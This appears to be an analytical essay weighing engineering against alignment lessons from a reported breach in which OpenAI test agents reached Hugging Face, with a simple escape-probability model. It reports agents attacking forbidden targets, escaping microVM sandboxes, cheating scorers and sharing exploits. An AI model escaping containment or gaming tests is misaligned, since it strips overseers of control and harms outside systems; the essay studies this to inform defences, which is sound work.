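People who agree on the facts of the July incident disagree about its main lesson. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), written by a security engineer, calls it an operational failure rather than a result about AI capability. Horatau points out that every agent could reach one shared component with network access, which is a classic mistake. Web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through the sandbox, so they limit the damage in advance, but OpenAI did not design for that.

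Dan Guido, the founder of Trail of Bits, described the incident as a containment failure with safeguards switched off, according to *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) concluded that models with the strongest hacking skills may need fully disconnected test environments.

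In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for holes. Cotra wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

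A simple calculation shows where the two views meet. Let $a$ be the chance that a run tries to escape and $b$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, so that

$$p = a\,b$$

Better alignment lowers $a$, and better engineering lowers $b$. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber, the model went after forbidden targets in 0.07% of cases, which gives a rough figure for $a$. If 1% of attempts succeeded, 100,000 runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one escape. Making either factor ten times smaller would reduce that chance to about 7%, and cutting both by that much would bring it below 1%.

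In practice the two factors are linked. The persistence that makes an agent keep trying also makes it more likely to succeed, and if agents can share discoveries, one agent's discovery raises $b$ for all the others. Neither factor is easy to measure. A low value of $a$ in a test may not carry over to a long search on an unsolvable problem, and $b$ changes with every new model.

The engineering side has the stronger case for simple loops. Random mutation has no motives to correct, and a candidate program that only takes and returns numbers needs so little access that an operator can block nearly every escape route. Safety during training also has to depend mostly on engineering. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, so nobody can yet rely on them to behave well.

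For skilled agents, Horatau is right about July, when ordinary good practice would probably have prevented the worst of the damage. But Cotra's argument better fits the October tests, in which OpenAI's own models escaped from microVMs even though the company had rebuilt its defences with such agents in mind. Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from cheating the scorer while staying inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts alignment research alongside secure environments and closer monitoring, and the evidence supports combining all three for a loop built on skilled agents.
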